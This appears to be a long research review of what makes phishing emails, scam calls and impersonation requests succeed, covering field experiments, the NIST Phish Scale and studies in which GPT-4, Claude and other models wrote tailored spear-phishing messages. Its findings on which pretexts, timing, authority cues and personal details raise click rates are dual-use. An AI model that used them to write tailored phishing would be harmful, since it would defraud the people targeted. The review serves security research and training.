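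In *F for Fake*, Blythe, Petrie and Clark (2011) counted the errors in 100 phishing emails that an anti-phishing website had archived over a few days in October 2009. They found no obvious mistakes in 38 percent, one or two in half, and three or more in only 11 percent. Nearly two thirds carried a logo. Many of the cleaner emails copied text from genuine bank advertising, so criminals could often produce decent prose without AI. This suggests that the typical phishing email left a model less to improve than the stereotype of error-filled scams implies. However, the archive doesn't show how many people each email fooled, and even one mistake in a supposed bank letter may be enough to give it away.

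To measure how a flaw affects compliance, researchers need to vary the flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the retailer Walmart did this in *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested 26 cues of five types in simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22 percent of recipients clicked and 16.81 percent reported the email. The study draws on the NIST Phish Scale, whose cues include spelling errors, spoofed domains and missing logos (Jacobs and Sharp, 2023).

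Preliminary results suggest that click rates did not differ between the types of cue. Cues could still reduce clicking, because the types would also show no difference if each one halved the click rate. Measuring the size of the effect would require a comparison with emails that contain fewer cues or none. The result is evidence against bad spelling being an especially strong warning sign, since spelling errors should then have reduced clicks more than other cues did.

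Even that conclusion is provisional. Jacobs and colleagues say the finding comes from their follow-up survey, which nearly 3,000 people completed, and people who answer a survey about phishing may not be typical of those who received the phishing messages. The click records could support a much more precise analysis. If each of the five types had about 10,000 recipients, the researchers could estimate the difference in click rates between any two types to within about 0.7 percentage points.

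In an older field experiment, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wrote to sellers in an online marketplace as if they were interested buyers, using reply links deliberately made to look suspicious. According to Tsow and Jakobsson's *Deceit and Deception*, between 4 and 14 percent of sellers used the links anyway, and greeting them by name made no significant difference. Some people who are busy with something else evidently act on a message despite a visible flaw, but without a version that had ordinary links, we can't tell how many others the flaw put off.

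### Judging emails on request

Authentic design has clearer effects in the laboratory. In *How persuasive is phishing email?*, Williams and Polage (2018) asked people to judge 20 emails that differed in several ways, including whether they had authentic design cues and whether they threatened a loss or promised a reward. Both significantly changed how people judged the emails.

Blythe and colleagues ran a survey in which 224 people tried to tell ten phishing emails from ten genuine advertisements and charity appeals. People found the five phishing emails with logos significantly harder to detect than the five without. The emails with and without logos were different messages, so the logos may have made the emails look official, or those emails may simply have had better stories or better text.

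The survey contains a hint that this is what happened. Thirty-two of the respondents were blind or partially sighted, and many blind people use a screen reader, which announces only that an image is present. If the logos worked through their appearance, they should have affected these respondents less. Blythe and colleagues expected this but found no difference between the two groups. With only 32 people, some of whom had partial sight, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but the result still leaves the effect of the logos in doubt.

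Blythe and colleagues counted errors in the archive but didn't test whether correcting them fooled more people, so the study is a poor source on spelling. They did ask respondents how suspicious they would be of mistakes in an official email, but the answers didn't predict how well they detected phishing. In separate interviews, eight blind computer users noticed misspellings at once, because a screen reader makes a misspelled word sound garbled. None of the sample scams fooled them, though they recognized some by an implausible story or an impersonal greeting rather than by spelling.

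Tsow and Jakobsson ran a tighter study in October 2006, in which 398 students rated screenshots of emails on a five-point scale from "certainly phishing" to "certainly not phishing". Each student saw one of two versions of an email. The versions had the same main text but differed in some design feature. A higher average means the email seemed more genuine.

| Email | Added feature | Without it | With it |
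|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payment notice | Richer graphics | 3.40 | 3.76* |
| Phishing email about a change to bank cards | Richer graphics | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Genuine offer of paperless statements | Small print at the foot | 3.05 | 3.66* |
| Genuine notice of a policy change | Security company's logo | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Phishing email offering $50 to open an account | Security company's logo | 2.40 | 2.69* |

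An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The graphics helped the payment notice but not the email about bank cards, and the logo helped the $50 offer but not the policy notice. Tsow and Jakobsson attribute this to how strong each message's story was. The email about bank cards told customers about an upcoming change that would affect them, and readers judged the email by that story. The $50 offer gave readers little reason to care, so they relied on its design.

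A polished appearance may help most when the pretext is weak, which would mean that both authenticity and circumstances matter. But Tsow and Jakobsson had predicted something else and arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. They describe narrative strength only loosely, and their emails also differed in length, links and personal details. A proper test would pair each of several strong and weak stories with both a plain and a polished design, and decide which stories are strong before collecting any ratings.

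The results also show that authenticity ratings can be badly wrong. The biggest gain came from a block of small print, which anyone can copy. In the second half of the survey, students rated a credit card company's real login page as less genuine than an imitation bank page with a misplaced hyphen, apparently because the real page's address didn't mention the card's name.

When both messages are competent and personal, judges barely distinguish human from AI writing. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, had GPT-4 and cybersecurity students write text messages to 25 volunteers, using details the volunteers had supplied about their jobs, hobbies and belongings. Each volunteer ranked 12 messages from most to least convincing. GPT-4's messages had an average rank of 6.41 and the students' 6.58, where 6.5 would mean no preference.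 This gap of less than a fifth of a place is very small, though Francia and colleagues describe the AI messages as more convincing. The volunteers also couldn't tell which messages were by AI.

### From judging an email to acting on one

The studies varied different things, which may partly explain why design raised trust in the laboratory but wording had so little visible effect in the workplace. The laboratory experiments added logos and graphics, whereas the field experiments compared two fluent texts. The results could all be correct if people notice a missing logo more than the difference between good and very good prose.

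The task also differs because researchers ask people in a test to look for fakes. In Blythe and colleagues' survey, respondents confidently identified 7.2 of the ten phishing emails but only 4.3 of the ten genuine ones, and some suspected that the survey itself was a phishing attack. An employee clearing an inbox is trying to get through the work, and most of the emails are real. If truth-default theory is right, this employee won't examine the logo until something else has caused suspicion. Ratings would then exaggerate the importance of details that people can find but usually don't look for.

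People can notice a flaw without acting on it. In *Understanding Phishing Email Processing and Perceived Trustworthiness Through Eye Tracking*, participants looked at threatening or urgent language before they looked at misspellings. The time they spent looking at these warning signs was not significantly related to how trustworthy they rated the email.

Some researchers have run laboratory experiments that give participants a task other than rating emails. Tsow and Jakobsson describe one by Wu, Miller and Garfinkel in which participants handled 20 emails for a fictional man, five of them simulated attacks. When the email looked good, between 33 and 45 percent of the attacks succeeded, even though participants had security toolbars. Handling email is closer to office work than rating it is, but the participants' own accounts were not at risk.

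Rating studies can isolate causes better than some field experiments. Tsow and Jakobsson could attribute a change in ratings to the graphics because they changed little else. Czybik and colleagues measured real clicks but changed the story along with the author, so the effect of either is harder to isolate. However, nobody knows how many more people would open an account because an offer scored 2.69 instead of 2.40, so ratings can't simply be converted into clicks.

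In the missing experiment, researchers would write one email, make a second version with several language errors, and send each to a random half of an organisation without asking anyone to judge them. If 4 percent of people clicked on the flawed version and 5 percent on the clean one, the researchers would need about 6,700 recipients for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The generic groups at Braunschweig had fewer than 2,000 each, but an exercise the size of Walmart's would be more than large enough.

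So far, the evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that differences in wording between competently written emails change compliance by a few percentage points at most, and usually by too little to detect. Removing gross errors may well matter more, particularly for readers who look for them. Some people who entered data in Bethany and colleagues' exercise said afterwards that they had checked the email for typos, so clean text may have removed an obstacle for them.

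### A new voice on the same script

The equivalent experiment for telephone fraud would keep the script fixed and change only the voice. Bhatti and colleagues did this with their scam calls, but gave listeners no request to comply with. Most listeners labelled six of the eight artificial clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI, so the artificial voices would have scored higher for authenticity than the human ones. The artificial voices also didn't imitate anyone in particular.

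*Hello, It's Me* (2021) comes closer to measuring compliance. It tested a synthesised copy of an interviewer's voice in an interview where participants had no reason to expect a fake. All 14 participants did what the voice asked, and none showed hesitation. In other tests, people were better at telling real speech from fake if they knew the speaker well or knew that some of the speech might be fake, so the trusted setting probably helped the deception succeed.

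All fourteen participants complied, but the experiment had no comparison group. People who have agreed to an interview normally answer the interviewer's questions, so they might also have answered a poor copy of the voice or a stranger who said the interviewer was ill. With so few participants, the true rate of compliance could also be as low as 77 percent. The experiment shows that a synthetic voice can be good enough for that situation, but not how much of the compliance was due to the resemblance.

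Bhatti and colleagues cite ViKing, a system that carries out whole scam calls by combining a language model with synthetic speech. In controlled experiments, it got people to disclose sensitive information at substantial rates. The script, the conversation and the voice together produced that result, so it too doesn't show how much authentic wording contributes. Bhatti and colleagues also cite research on telephone scams in which people often complied despite voicing suspicion, so a voice that sounds wrong may not end the call.

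An experiment on the family-emergency scam would need at least two versions of the same call, one in a good copy of the relative's voice and one in a poor copy with an excuse for the difference, such as a broken nose. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and it would be hard to run ethically because the call would distress people even if the researchers stopped it before any money moved. A workplace version, with a colleague's voice and a harmless request, would be easier to justify and could show whether people comply as often with a poor copy and an excuse as with a good copy.

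## How much do the pretext and its timing add?

In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, replacing a professional writer with GPT-4 changed the click rate by at most 3.7 percentage points, while the click rate for the supervisor's request was about 17 points higher than for the job offer. The supposed sender and the request changed along with the story, so the pretext may not account for all 17 points. Still, the gap is large enough that evaluators who score wording may be measuring the smaller part of what makes people comply.

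### Rating an email for a particular reader

Organisations that send their staff simulated phishing emails need to know whether a high click rate means the staff were careless or the email was hard to recognise as phishing. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, argued that organisations should expect click rates to vary with this difficulty and proposed a way to rate it. The current instructions for the scale are in Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*.

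The rater starts by counting the email's cues. An email with fewer cues is harder to detect. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling mistakes, link text that hides the real address, a missing logo, a generic greeting and time pressure. Every instance counts, so five language mistakes are five cues. A total of 1 to 8 is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many".

Next, someone who knows the recipients' work scores premise alignment. There are five elements, and each gets an even number from 0 (irrelevant) to 8 (extremely relevant):

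premise alignment = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ − *E*₅.

*E*₁ is how closely the email mimics a workplace process, *E*₂ its relevance to the recipient's job, *E*₃ its fit with current events, and *E*₄ how much the recipient would worry about not clicking. The rater subtracts *E*₅, the recipient's exposure to training or warnings, because that exposure should help people spot the fake. The result runs from −8 to 32, where up to 10 is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong.

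The rater then looks up the difficulty of detection:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

Suppose an email tells hospital staff that a supplier's invoice is overdue and that deliveries will stop unless the recipient approves the payment today. It has two spelling mistakes, a display name that hides the sender's address, link text that hides the destination, no logo, no personal greeting and no contact details. With the deadline, the threat and the imitation of a business process, that makes ten cues. An accounts clerk and a nurse with the same training each receive the email in the last week of the hospital's financial year.

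| Element | Accounts clerk | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics a workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Relevant to the job | 8 | 0 |
| Fits current events | 6 | 2 |
| Worry about not clicking | 6 | 2 |
| Training and warnings (subtracted) | 4 | 4 |
| Premise alignment | 24 (strong) | 2 (weak) |
| Difficulty of detection | Very difficult | Moderate to least difficult |

A panel of strangers would give this email a single authenticity score, but by NIST's method it is a serious threat to the clerk and a weak one to the nurse. If an AI model corrected the two spelling mistakes, the number of cues would fall to eight, which counts as "few". The email would then be moderately difficult for the nurse to detect. Its rating for the clerk would not change, because it is already at the top of the scale.

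This arithmetic is based on NIST's assumptions, so it is not evidence that the clerk would click more often. The two parts of the scale also overlap. Imitating a business process or making a threat adds a cue, which should make the email easier to detect, but it also raises premise alignment, which should make it harder. According to the guide, two of its five types of cue, containing 13 of the 23 cues, are mostly about the premise. Conversely, a sender's address that resembles the organisation's own raises the score for workplace relevance, though it is arguably a matter of stylistic fidelity. A cue count is therefore a poor measure of how authentic an email looks, and the alignment score reflects more than the email's story.

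### Do the ratings predict clicks?

NIST developed the scale from more than four years of its own phishing exercises, according to Dawkins, Greene and Jacobs in *The New NIST Phish Scale, Revealing Why End Users Click*. Those exercises can't test the scale independently, because a scale built to explain a set of click rates should fit them fairly well. Since the final rating combines cues with alignment, even a good fit wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

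Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale at an American financial technology company. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees to one of two kinds of training or to none, then sent each one simulated phishing email from a set of 19. The company's IT security staff had sorted the emails by difficulty. Employees clicked on 7.0 percent of the easy emails, 8.7 percent of the medium ones and 15.0 percent of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis describe this as the first large-scale validation of the scale.

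Their published ratings of the emails don't support this. The hard emails had slightly more cues than the easy ones (15.4 on average, compared with 14.9) and slightly weaker premises (2.1 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.4), when they should have had fewer cues and stronger premises. None had few cues. Two emails have identical scores, yet the one with a spreadsheet attached is in the easy group and the one with a Word document attached is in the hard group. Under the NIST guide's rules, the only two listed emails that would be very difficult to detect are in the easy group, and the two that would clearly be least difficult are in the hard group.

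So something about the "hard" emails doubled the click rate, but the ratings don't show what it was. The security staff may have recognised a good lure by instinct but scored its parts inaccurately, or the published scores may contain mistakes. Either way, the study can't separate the effect of the pretext from that of the cues. It also left out very distressing stories, such as family emergencies, at the company's request, so it didn't test the kind of pretext that deceived the Flavins.

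The study does cast doubt on one element of premise alignment, the rater's option to subtract up to 8 points for training. Neither kind of training significantly reduced clicks. About 10.5 percent of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of untrained ones. A warning about a specific scam might still work much better than a general course.

Rozema and Davis wonder whether the scale will remain relevant when AI-written emails no longer contain the traditional flaws. Its cue count may well become much less useful. But if every email had few cues, only premise alignment would affect the difficulty rating, and that half of the scale would matter more.

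### Ten emails to hospital staff

The widest range of click rates comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health. Each of the 19,789 employees received one email a month. The ten different emails all came from the library of the security company Proofpoint and were randomly assigned to groups of employees.

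| Story | Supposed sender | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email account suspended | IT security | 1.8% |
| Password stolen | IT support | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment approaching | Human resources | 7.6% |
| Shared document | Unknown person | 9.0% |
| Shared medical file | Unknown doctor | 9.2% |
| Document to review | Financial firm | 9.6% |
| New evacuation plan | Human resources | 10.3% |
| Speeding ticket | Traffic enforcement | 18.6% |
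| New dress code | Human resources | 27.7% |
| New vacation and sick-leave policy | Human resources | 30.8% |

Each email went to at least 4,900 people, so chance can't explain the large differences. The supposed sender can't explain them all either, because the four emails from human resources range from 7.6 to 30.8 percent. Two of those four were both about staff benefits. The gap between them may exist because everyone cares about time off, whereas enrolment concerns people for a few weeks a year.

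But nobody rated the emails' cues. The vacation email may have looked more professional than the enrolment email or had a more obvious link, and the enrolment email had several links where others had one. The dress-code email also threatened disciplinary action. Random assignment made the groups of employees comparable, so the emails caused the differences in clicks, but we can't tell which features were responsible. If using a single supplier kept the standard of writing fairly even, which is an assumption, then most of the 29-point range would come from the story, the sender and the request.

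The monthly records also show that clicks were only slightly concentrated among more gullible employees. In the first month 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. If all employees had been equally likely to click on any given email, the monthly click rates imply that about 65 percent would have clicked by then. For most employees, ignoring a password warning was therefore not evidence that they would ignore a pretext that suited them better. For an evaluator, a model's success with one pretext may be a poor guide to what it could achieve by trying eight.

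Ho and colleagues found that the choice of email affected click rates far more than the training that appeared when someone clicked. Employees who received the training had a click rate only 1.7 percentage points lower on average than those who did not.

### Tailored emails by people and by AI

A tailored pretext is meant to suit every recipient, whereas a generic one suits some by luck. AI can now do the research this requires. For *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They didn't know that the emails would be simulated phishing or that the researchers would record clicks.

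An AI agent based on GPT-4o searched the web for information about people in two of the four groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails sent to them. Both models date from 2024.

| Group | Fit with the recipient | Offer | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Mentions researchers and a university | Research workshop with a fee | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | One email to suit any researcher | Research collaboration with a well-known university | 13 of 24 (54%) |
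| AI | Written from a profile of each person | Varied by person | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI with human help | As above, with corrections where needed | Varied by person | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The jump from 12 to 54 percent can't depend on having an AI write the emails, because human experts achieved the same rate. It can't be the effect of tailoring alone either. The researchers adapted the generic email from real spam and edited it until email providers stopped blocking it. The other emails fit the recipient more closely, but they also had better writing, a more attractive offer and a more plausible sender. The total doesn't show how much each difference contributed, since it would be 54 percent whether tailoring added 30 points and better writing 12, or the reverse.

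Separating the effect of tailoring from that of polish would require plain and polished versions of both a generic and a tailored email, and the experiment did not include a polished generic email written by AI. In the closest field evidence, Czybik and colleagues found that among people with public profiles, AI spear phishing had about 1.8 times the click rate of competent generic emails. That is a much smaller gain than the more than fourfold difference in this experiment.

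The tie between AI and the human experts is also hard to interpret. The AI emails drew on each person's projects and interests, while the experts wrote one email for everybody. If closer tailoring helps, the AI emails must have been worse in some other way to get the same click rate. But the sample was so small that the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction, so there may have been no tie to explain. Heiding and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which people's emails did better than GPT-4's, doesn't settle this, because the two experiments used different models and tailored the emails to different degrees.

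Comparing the two AI groups comes closest to testing wording. Human reviewers changed the text of 48 percent of the emails in the assisted group, usually just a word or two, and corrected the research in 8 percent. The assisted group's click rate was 2 percentage points higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

A formatting mistake by the researchers provided another hint. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the next 25 words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct version, and only one mentioned the fault. The difference could easily be chance, and a bigger link is easier to notice. But the visible flaw evidently didn't ruin an email that offered researchers something they wanted.

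When the researchers asked people why they had trusted or distrusted the email, about 40 percent of those in the AI groups mentioned its personal relevance, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and nobody in the generic group. People praised the presentation of the AI and expert emails equally often. These explanations are weak evidence, for the same reasons as the interviews with victims in Exeter's research, but they suggest recipients noticed the tailoring.

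AI might matter most in finding a pretext, which accounted for about 70 percent of the labour it saved. When the researchers did the work by hand for four people, they spent an average of 23 minutes on research and 10 on writing each email. The AI system did both for about four cents, and its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88 percent of cases.

### Personal details from social media

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) went further in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* and tried to measure what personal context contributes. They gave public Instagram posts by 200 people to five models, all well behind today's, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3. The models wrote 17,916 emails, which the researchers compared with 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an anti-phishing clearing house. Three AI judges marked whether each email had qualities such as personalisation and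 a credible sender.

| Quality | AI emails, range across models | Real phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 75–92% | 9% |
| Credible sender | 57–88% | 15% |
| Natural language | About 100% | 51% |
| Specific request | 79–94% | 64% |
| Technical sophistication | 98–100% | 78% |

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the social-media context rather than from fluency, arguing that the gaps are largest for personalisation and sender credibility and smaller for writing quality. But they count only the last two rows of the table as writing quality and leave out natural language, where the gap is 49 points, about as large as some of the gaps for a credible sender. Fluency may therefore have contributed much more than they allow.

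To measure how much the pretext and its timing add, researchers could have the same models write emails without the Instagram posts and see how far the scores fall. The published comparison has no such group. Its real phishing emails are also a weak baseline because they came from reports of phishing, and an email that fooled everyone who received it would never have been reported.

Very little of the context ended up in the emails. A person's posts mentioned an average of eight or nine specific things, such as people and places. The emails mentioned between 17 and 50, but only one or two came from the posts, and the models made up most of the rest. An invented colleague may look as personal as a real one to a judge, but the target would know that the colleague doesn't exist.

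The researchers never sent the emails to their targets. Instead, they asked 70 online participants to rate a few emails each for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. Genuine office emails scored about 3, so participants found the AI's phishing no more suspicious than real correspondence. AI emails that seemed more personal also tended to seem less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49. This fits the view that context matters, but the raters were strangers to the targets and couldn't check the details. The study shows that AI can write emails that look tailored. Its scores measure something like authenticity, so they can't establish that the tailoring would make anyone comply.

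The paper also cites an older experiment in which using the target's social network raised the success rate from 16 to 72 percent, though that result reflects relationships as much as context.

### Arriving at the right moment

The same pretext can fit better or worse depending on when it arrives. A delivery notice is more plausible to someone waiting for a parcel, and a message about a new policy is more plausible in the week the policy changes. In the Phish Scale, timing falls under the current events element, which can add up to 8 points, just enough to raise an email from weak alignment (10) to strong (18). Dawkins and Jacobs say, for example, that a Valentine's email would score high in mid-February and an invitation to an office winter party would score low in midsummer.

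In the fintech study, the raters gave the highest premise score to notices that an email had not been delivered, because such notices are routine. But a notice like that makes sense only to someone who has just sent an email. Most recipients probably hadn't, which may be why these notices were in the group with a 7 percent click rate. This is a guess, because Rozema and Davis don't give a rate for each email. The scale's raters can usually judge only whether a type of message is familiar, not whether the recipient is expecting one.

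Heiding and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, had all signed up for emails related to their work, so they were expecting one when it arrived soon afterwards. That may partly explain why more than half clicked on the better emails, a far higher rate than any at UC San Diego Health. It can't explain the gap between the generic emails and the others, since all four groups had signed up in the same way.

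There is little field data on how much mentioning a current event helps an email. Bethany and colleagues' eclipse email referred to a real, upcoming event, but no copy was sent at another time of year, so we can't tell how much the timing helped. In the Instagram study, one email wished a woman a happy birthday based on a post about her birthday. The posts covered a whole year, and the judges checked whether a detail appeared in them, so a greeting sent six months late could still have counted as relevant. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would use only recent posts.

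The hospital study could have measured timing better, because different random groups received the emails in different orders. Ho and colleagues controlled for the month only to keep seasonal differences from distorting their estimates of training's effect, and they don't report the effect of the month itself. Researchers could test timing directly by sending the benefits email to one random group just before enrolment opens and to another group months away from it. With 4,900 people in each group and a click rate near 7.6 percent, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 percentage points.

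Workload is a common explanation for careless clicks, and it fits truth-default theory because busy people have less attention for doubts. But none of these field studies reports how busy the recipients were. Hospital staff might be more likely to click at the end of a long shift, or they might be too busy to open the email.

Heiding and colleagues sent all their emails between 10:30 a.m. and 2 p.m., following published advice on when people are most likely to click. Using one window for everyone was sensible for comparing the groups, but the experiment can't test that advice. The time of day could well matter, because people react quickly. At the fintech company, half of the employees who reported an email did so within 21 minutes, so they probably judged it while still doing whatever they were doing when it arrived.

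## Do authority and urgency make people comply?

At UC San Diego Health, under 2 percent of staff clicked on warnings from "IT" about a suspended account or a stolen password, while 27.7 percent clicked on the dress-code email, which threatened disciplinary action. All three appeared to come from an official sender and gave staff a reason to worry, so the combination doesn't guarantee many clicks. Yet Stajano and Wilson include obedience to authority and time pressure among their seven principles, and fraud warnings routinely mention both. Experimental results differ on how much either one increases compliance.

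### A role, a position and a deadline

A fraudster can claim two kinds of authority. He can claim a role that explains why a stranger is asking, such as working for the bank's security team or the tax office. Or he can pose as someone with power over the target, such as their manager, who could hold a refusal against them. Anyone can apply pressure without either kind of authority by setting a deadline or making a threat, as a seller does by saying that the offer ends tonight.

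Short fraudulent emails in a manager's name combine authority with urgency. Typically the "manager" is stuck in a meeting and needs someone to make a payment or buy gift cards before it ends. The meeting also explains why the employee can't phone to check. The emails are so short that there is little style to get wrong, and real managers also write curtly when they are busy. In *The psychology of phishing*, Auer draws on his work as a penetration tester, attacking organisations at their request to find weaknesses. In his experience, obedience and urgency work better than curiosity, and staff will most likely do what their boss asks without question. That is one practitioner's impression, but it fits Bethany and colleagues' experiment, in which the supervisor's request got the most clicks whoever wrote it.

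A manager's name may also bring compliance from people who have doubts. Suppose an employee thinks the email is genuine with probability *p*. Ignoring a genuine request would cost the employee *R*, mostly in the manager's annoyance, and obeying a fake one would cost *L*. Obeying is the better choice if

*p* · *R* > (1 − *p*) · *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L*/(*L* + *R*).

If annoying the manager is as bad as falling for a fake, the employee should obey when more than 50 percent sure that the message is real. If annoying the manager is three times as bad, 25 percent is enough. If the request comes from a stranger, and annoying them is only a ninth as bad as falling for a fake, the employee would need to be 90 percent sure. Checking is usually better than either obeying or refusing, so the sender mentions a deadline and a meeting to make checking awkward. Few people calculate like this,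 but the inequality shows how a message that the employee half suspects could still succeed.

### The doctor on the telephone

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested whether nurses would obey an unverified caller. A man telephoned 22 nurses on their wards, called himself Dr Smith, a name they didn't know, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a harmless drug invented for the study. The label on the box gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow doctors to order drugs by telephone. The caller said he would arrive in about ten minutes to sign the order and wanted the drug to have started working by then. Twenty-one of the nurses were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them.

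The nurses had never heard of Dr Smith, so the caller only had to sound like a doctor, not like a particular person. He both claimed to be a doctor and gave a deadline, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Rank and Jacobson failed to replicate the result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real doctor on the staff and ordered an overdose of Valium, and only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give it. If authority alone made nurses obey, a real doctor's name should have worked at least as well as an unknown one. But these nurses knew Valium, could recognise the dose as wrong, and were free to talk to colleagues. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have changed in eleven years. With so many differences, the two experiments can't show what caused the drop in compliance, but they do show that compliance with a doctor's order can fall sharply when the circumstances change.

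### Orders and offers by email

Most phishing experiments on influence use the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles: authority, scarcity (an offer limited in time or number), social proof (other people have already done it), liking, consistency with earlier commitments, and reciprocation (the wish to return a favour). Scarcity is the closest of these to urgency, although missing an offer is less serious than losing an account.

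For *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent more than 2,600 people phishing messages that used different techniques. Recipients were more vulnerable to techniques that left them feeling they were choosing freely, and less vulnerable to those that relied on a made-up shared history with the sender. In *Breaching the Human Firewall*, Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues (2015) found authority the least effective technique. They contrast this result with an experiment by Halevi and co-authors, who sent phishing emails to people's ordinary inboxes and found authority the most effective.

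Wright and colleagues' theory offers a reason for the weak result, since an order leaves little room for free choice. The poor result for invented history is simpler to explain, because recipients can check it against their own memories. They know whether they did the sender a favour last month, but few know offhand whether their bank has a fraud team in Leeds.

In the largest of these experiments, by contrast, the main finding was that employees were more likely to click on a phishing email if it contained signs of authority. In *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) took nine simulated spear phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees over six weeks, and rated each one for signs of authority and urgency.

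This result is less certain than the number of employees suggests, because it compares only nine emails. If their click rates varied as widely as those of the ten hospital emails, sorting them at random into groups of four and five would produce averages at least 6 or 7 points apart about one time in three. Testing more employees would make each email's click rate more precise, but there would still be only nine emails to compare. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021), which analyzed a long series of simulated attacks on employees, also found that authority had the most significant positive influence on clicking, so the workplace result doesn't rest on one set of messages.

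*Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks* (Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2017) compared about 100 adults aged 18 to 37 with about 60 aged 62 to 89. Every participant received a spear phishing email each day for 21 days. The emails varied in the technique they used and the area of life they concerned, such as health or money. Scarcity worked best on the younger group and reciprocation on the older one, while authority worked on both. Emails about legal matters got the most clicks in both groups.

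*Cyber Social Engineering and Phishing* (Oliveira, 2017) reports that 43 percent of participants clicked at least once, but the chance of a click on any one email was only 3.2 percent for older adults and 2.9 percent for younger ones. That is roughly 100 clicks in the whole experiment. With six techniques, each got about ten clicks from the younger group and six or seven from the older one, so a few more or fewer clicks could change the ranking of the techniques. The overall age difference is also tiny and comes mainly from older women. *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (Lin, Rocha and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same design, found that younger users became less susceptible over the three weeks and older users did not.

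The techniques were also hard to separate. A notice about a fine or an arrest carries the authority of the state, even if the researchers wrote it to test scarcity. The success of legal emails may therefore be further evidence that people comply with authority, or that they fear the consequences of ignoring a court.

### Handing over the office keys

In-person requests don't depend on how well an email imitates its sender. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people acting as offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and followed a script to ask for their keys. Half the offenders used authority. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the employees about this kind of deception.

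Among employees who had received no warning, 62.5 percent gave up their keys, compared with 37.0 percent of those who had been warned. Authority made no significant difference, but with roughly 59 employees on each side of that comparison, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true effect of ten percentage points. It is therefore stronger evidence that strangers can get people's keys without authority than that authority has no effect.

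Bullée's 2017 thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, which includes a larger version of this experiment, reports no effect of authority across requests made in person, by email and by telephone. In the email experiment, with 593 people, a personalised opening sentence raised compliance from 19.3 to 28.9 percent. In the telephone experiment, callers told employees that their computers were sending spam and that running a program from an unfamiliar website would stop it. In the first round, which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues describe in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, 46 percent of employees who had not been warned followed the instructions. Among the 92 employees covered in the thesis, 40 percent of those who had not been warned did so, compared with 17.2 percent of those who had.

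People who only imagined these situations predicted less compliance than the experiments found. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* describes a survey of Dutch academic researchers in which 3 percent said they would give a stranger their office key and nobody said they would install the software. Hofling's team had found the same gap. They described the telephone order to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students, and 10 of the nurses and all of the students said they would have refused. The Exeter team's results with prize letters suggested that authenticity panels have the same problem.

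### An agency that did not exist

Government impersonation depends heavily on a claimed role. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of scam on 644 members of a long-running study of ageing near Chicago, whose average age was 85.6. The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted participants by post, by telephone and, where they had an address, by email. A live agent told them about suspicious activity on a file linked to their Social Security and Medicare benefits and asked them to verify their details. Participants had not agreed to this deception, and the researchers planned to explain it to them afterwards.

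| Response | People | Share of all 644 | Share of the 203 who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called | 441 | 68.5% | – |
| Sceptical, gave no information | 97 | 15.1% | 48% |
| Engaged without scepticism or gave information | 106 | 16.4% | 52% |

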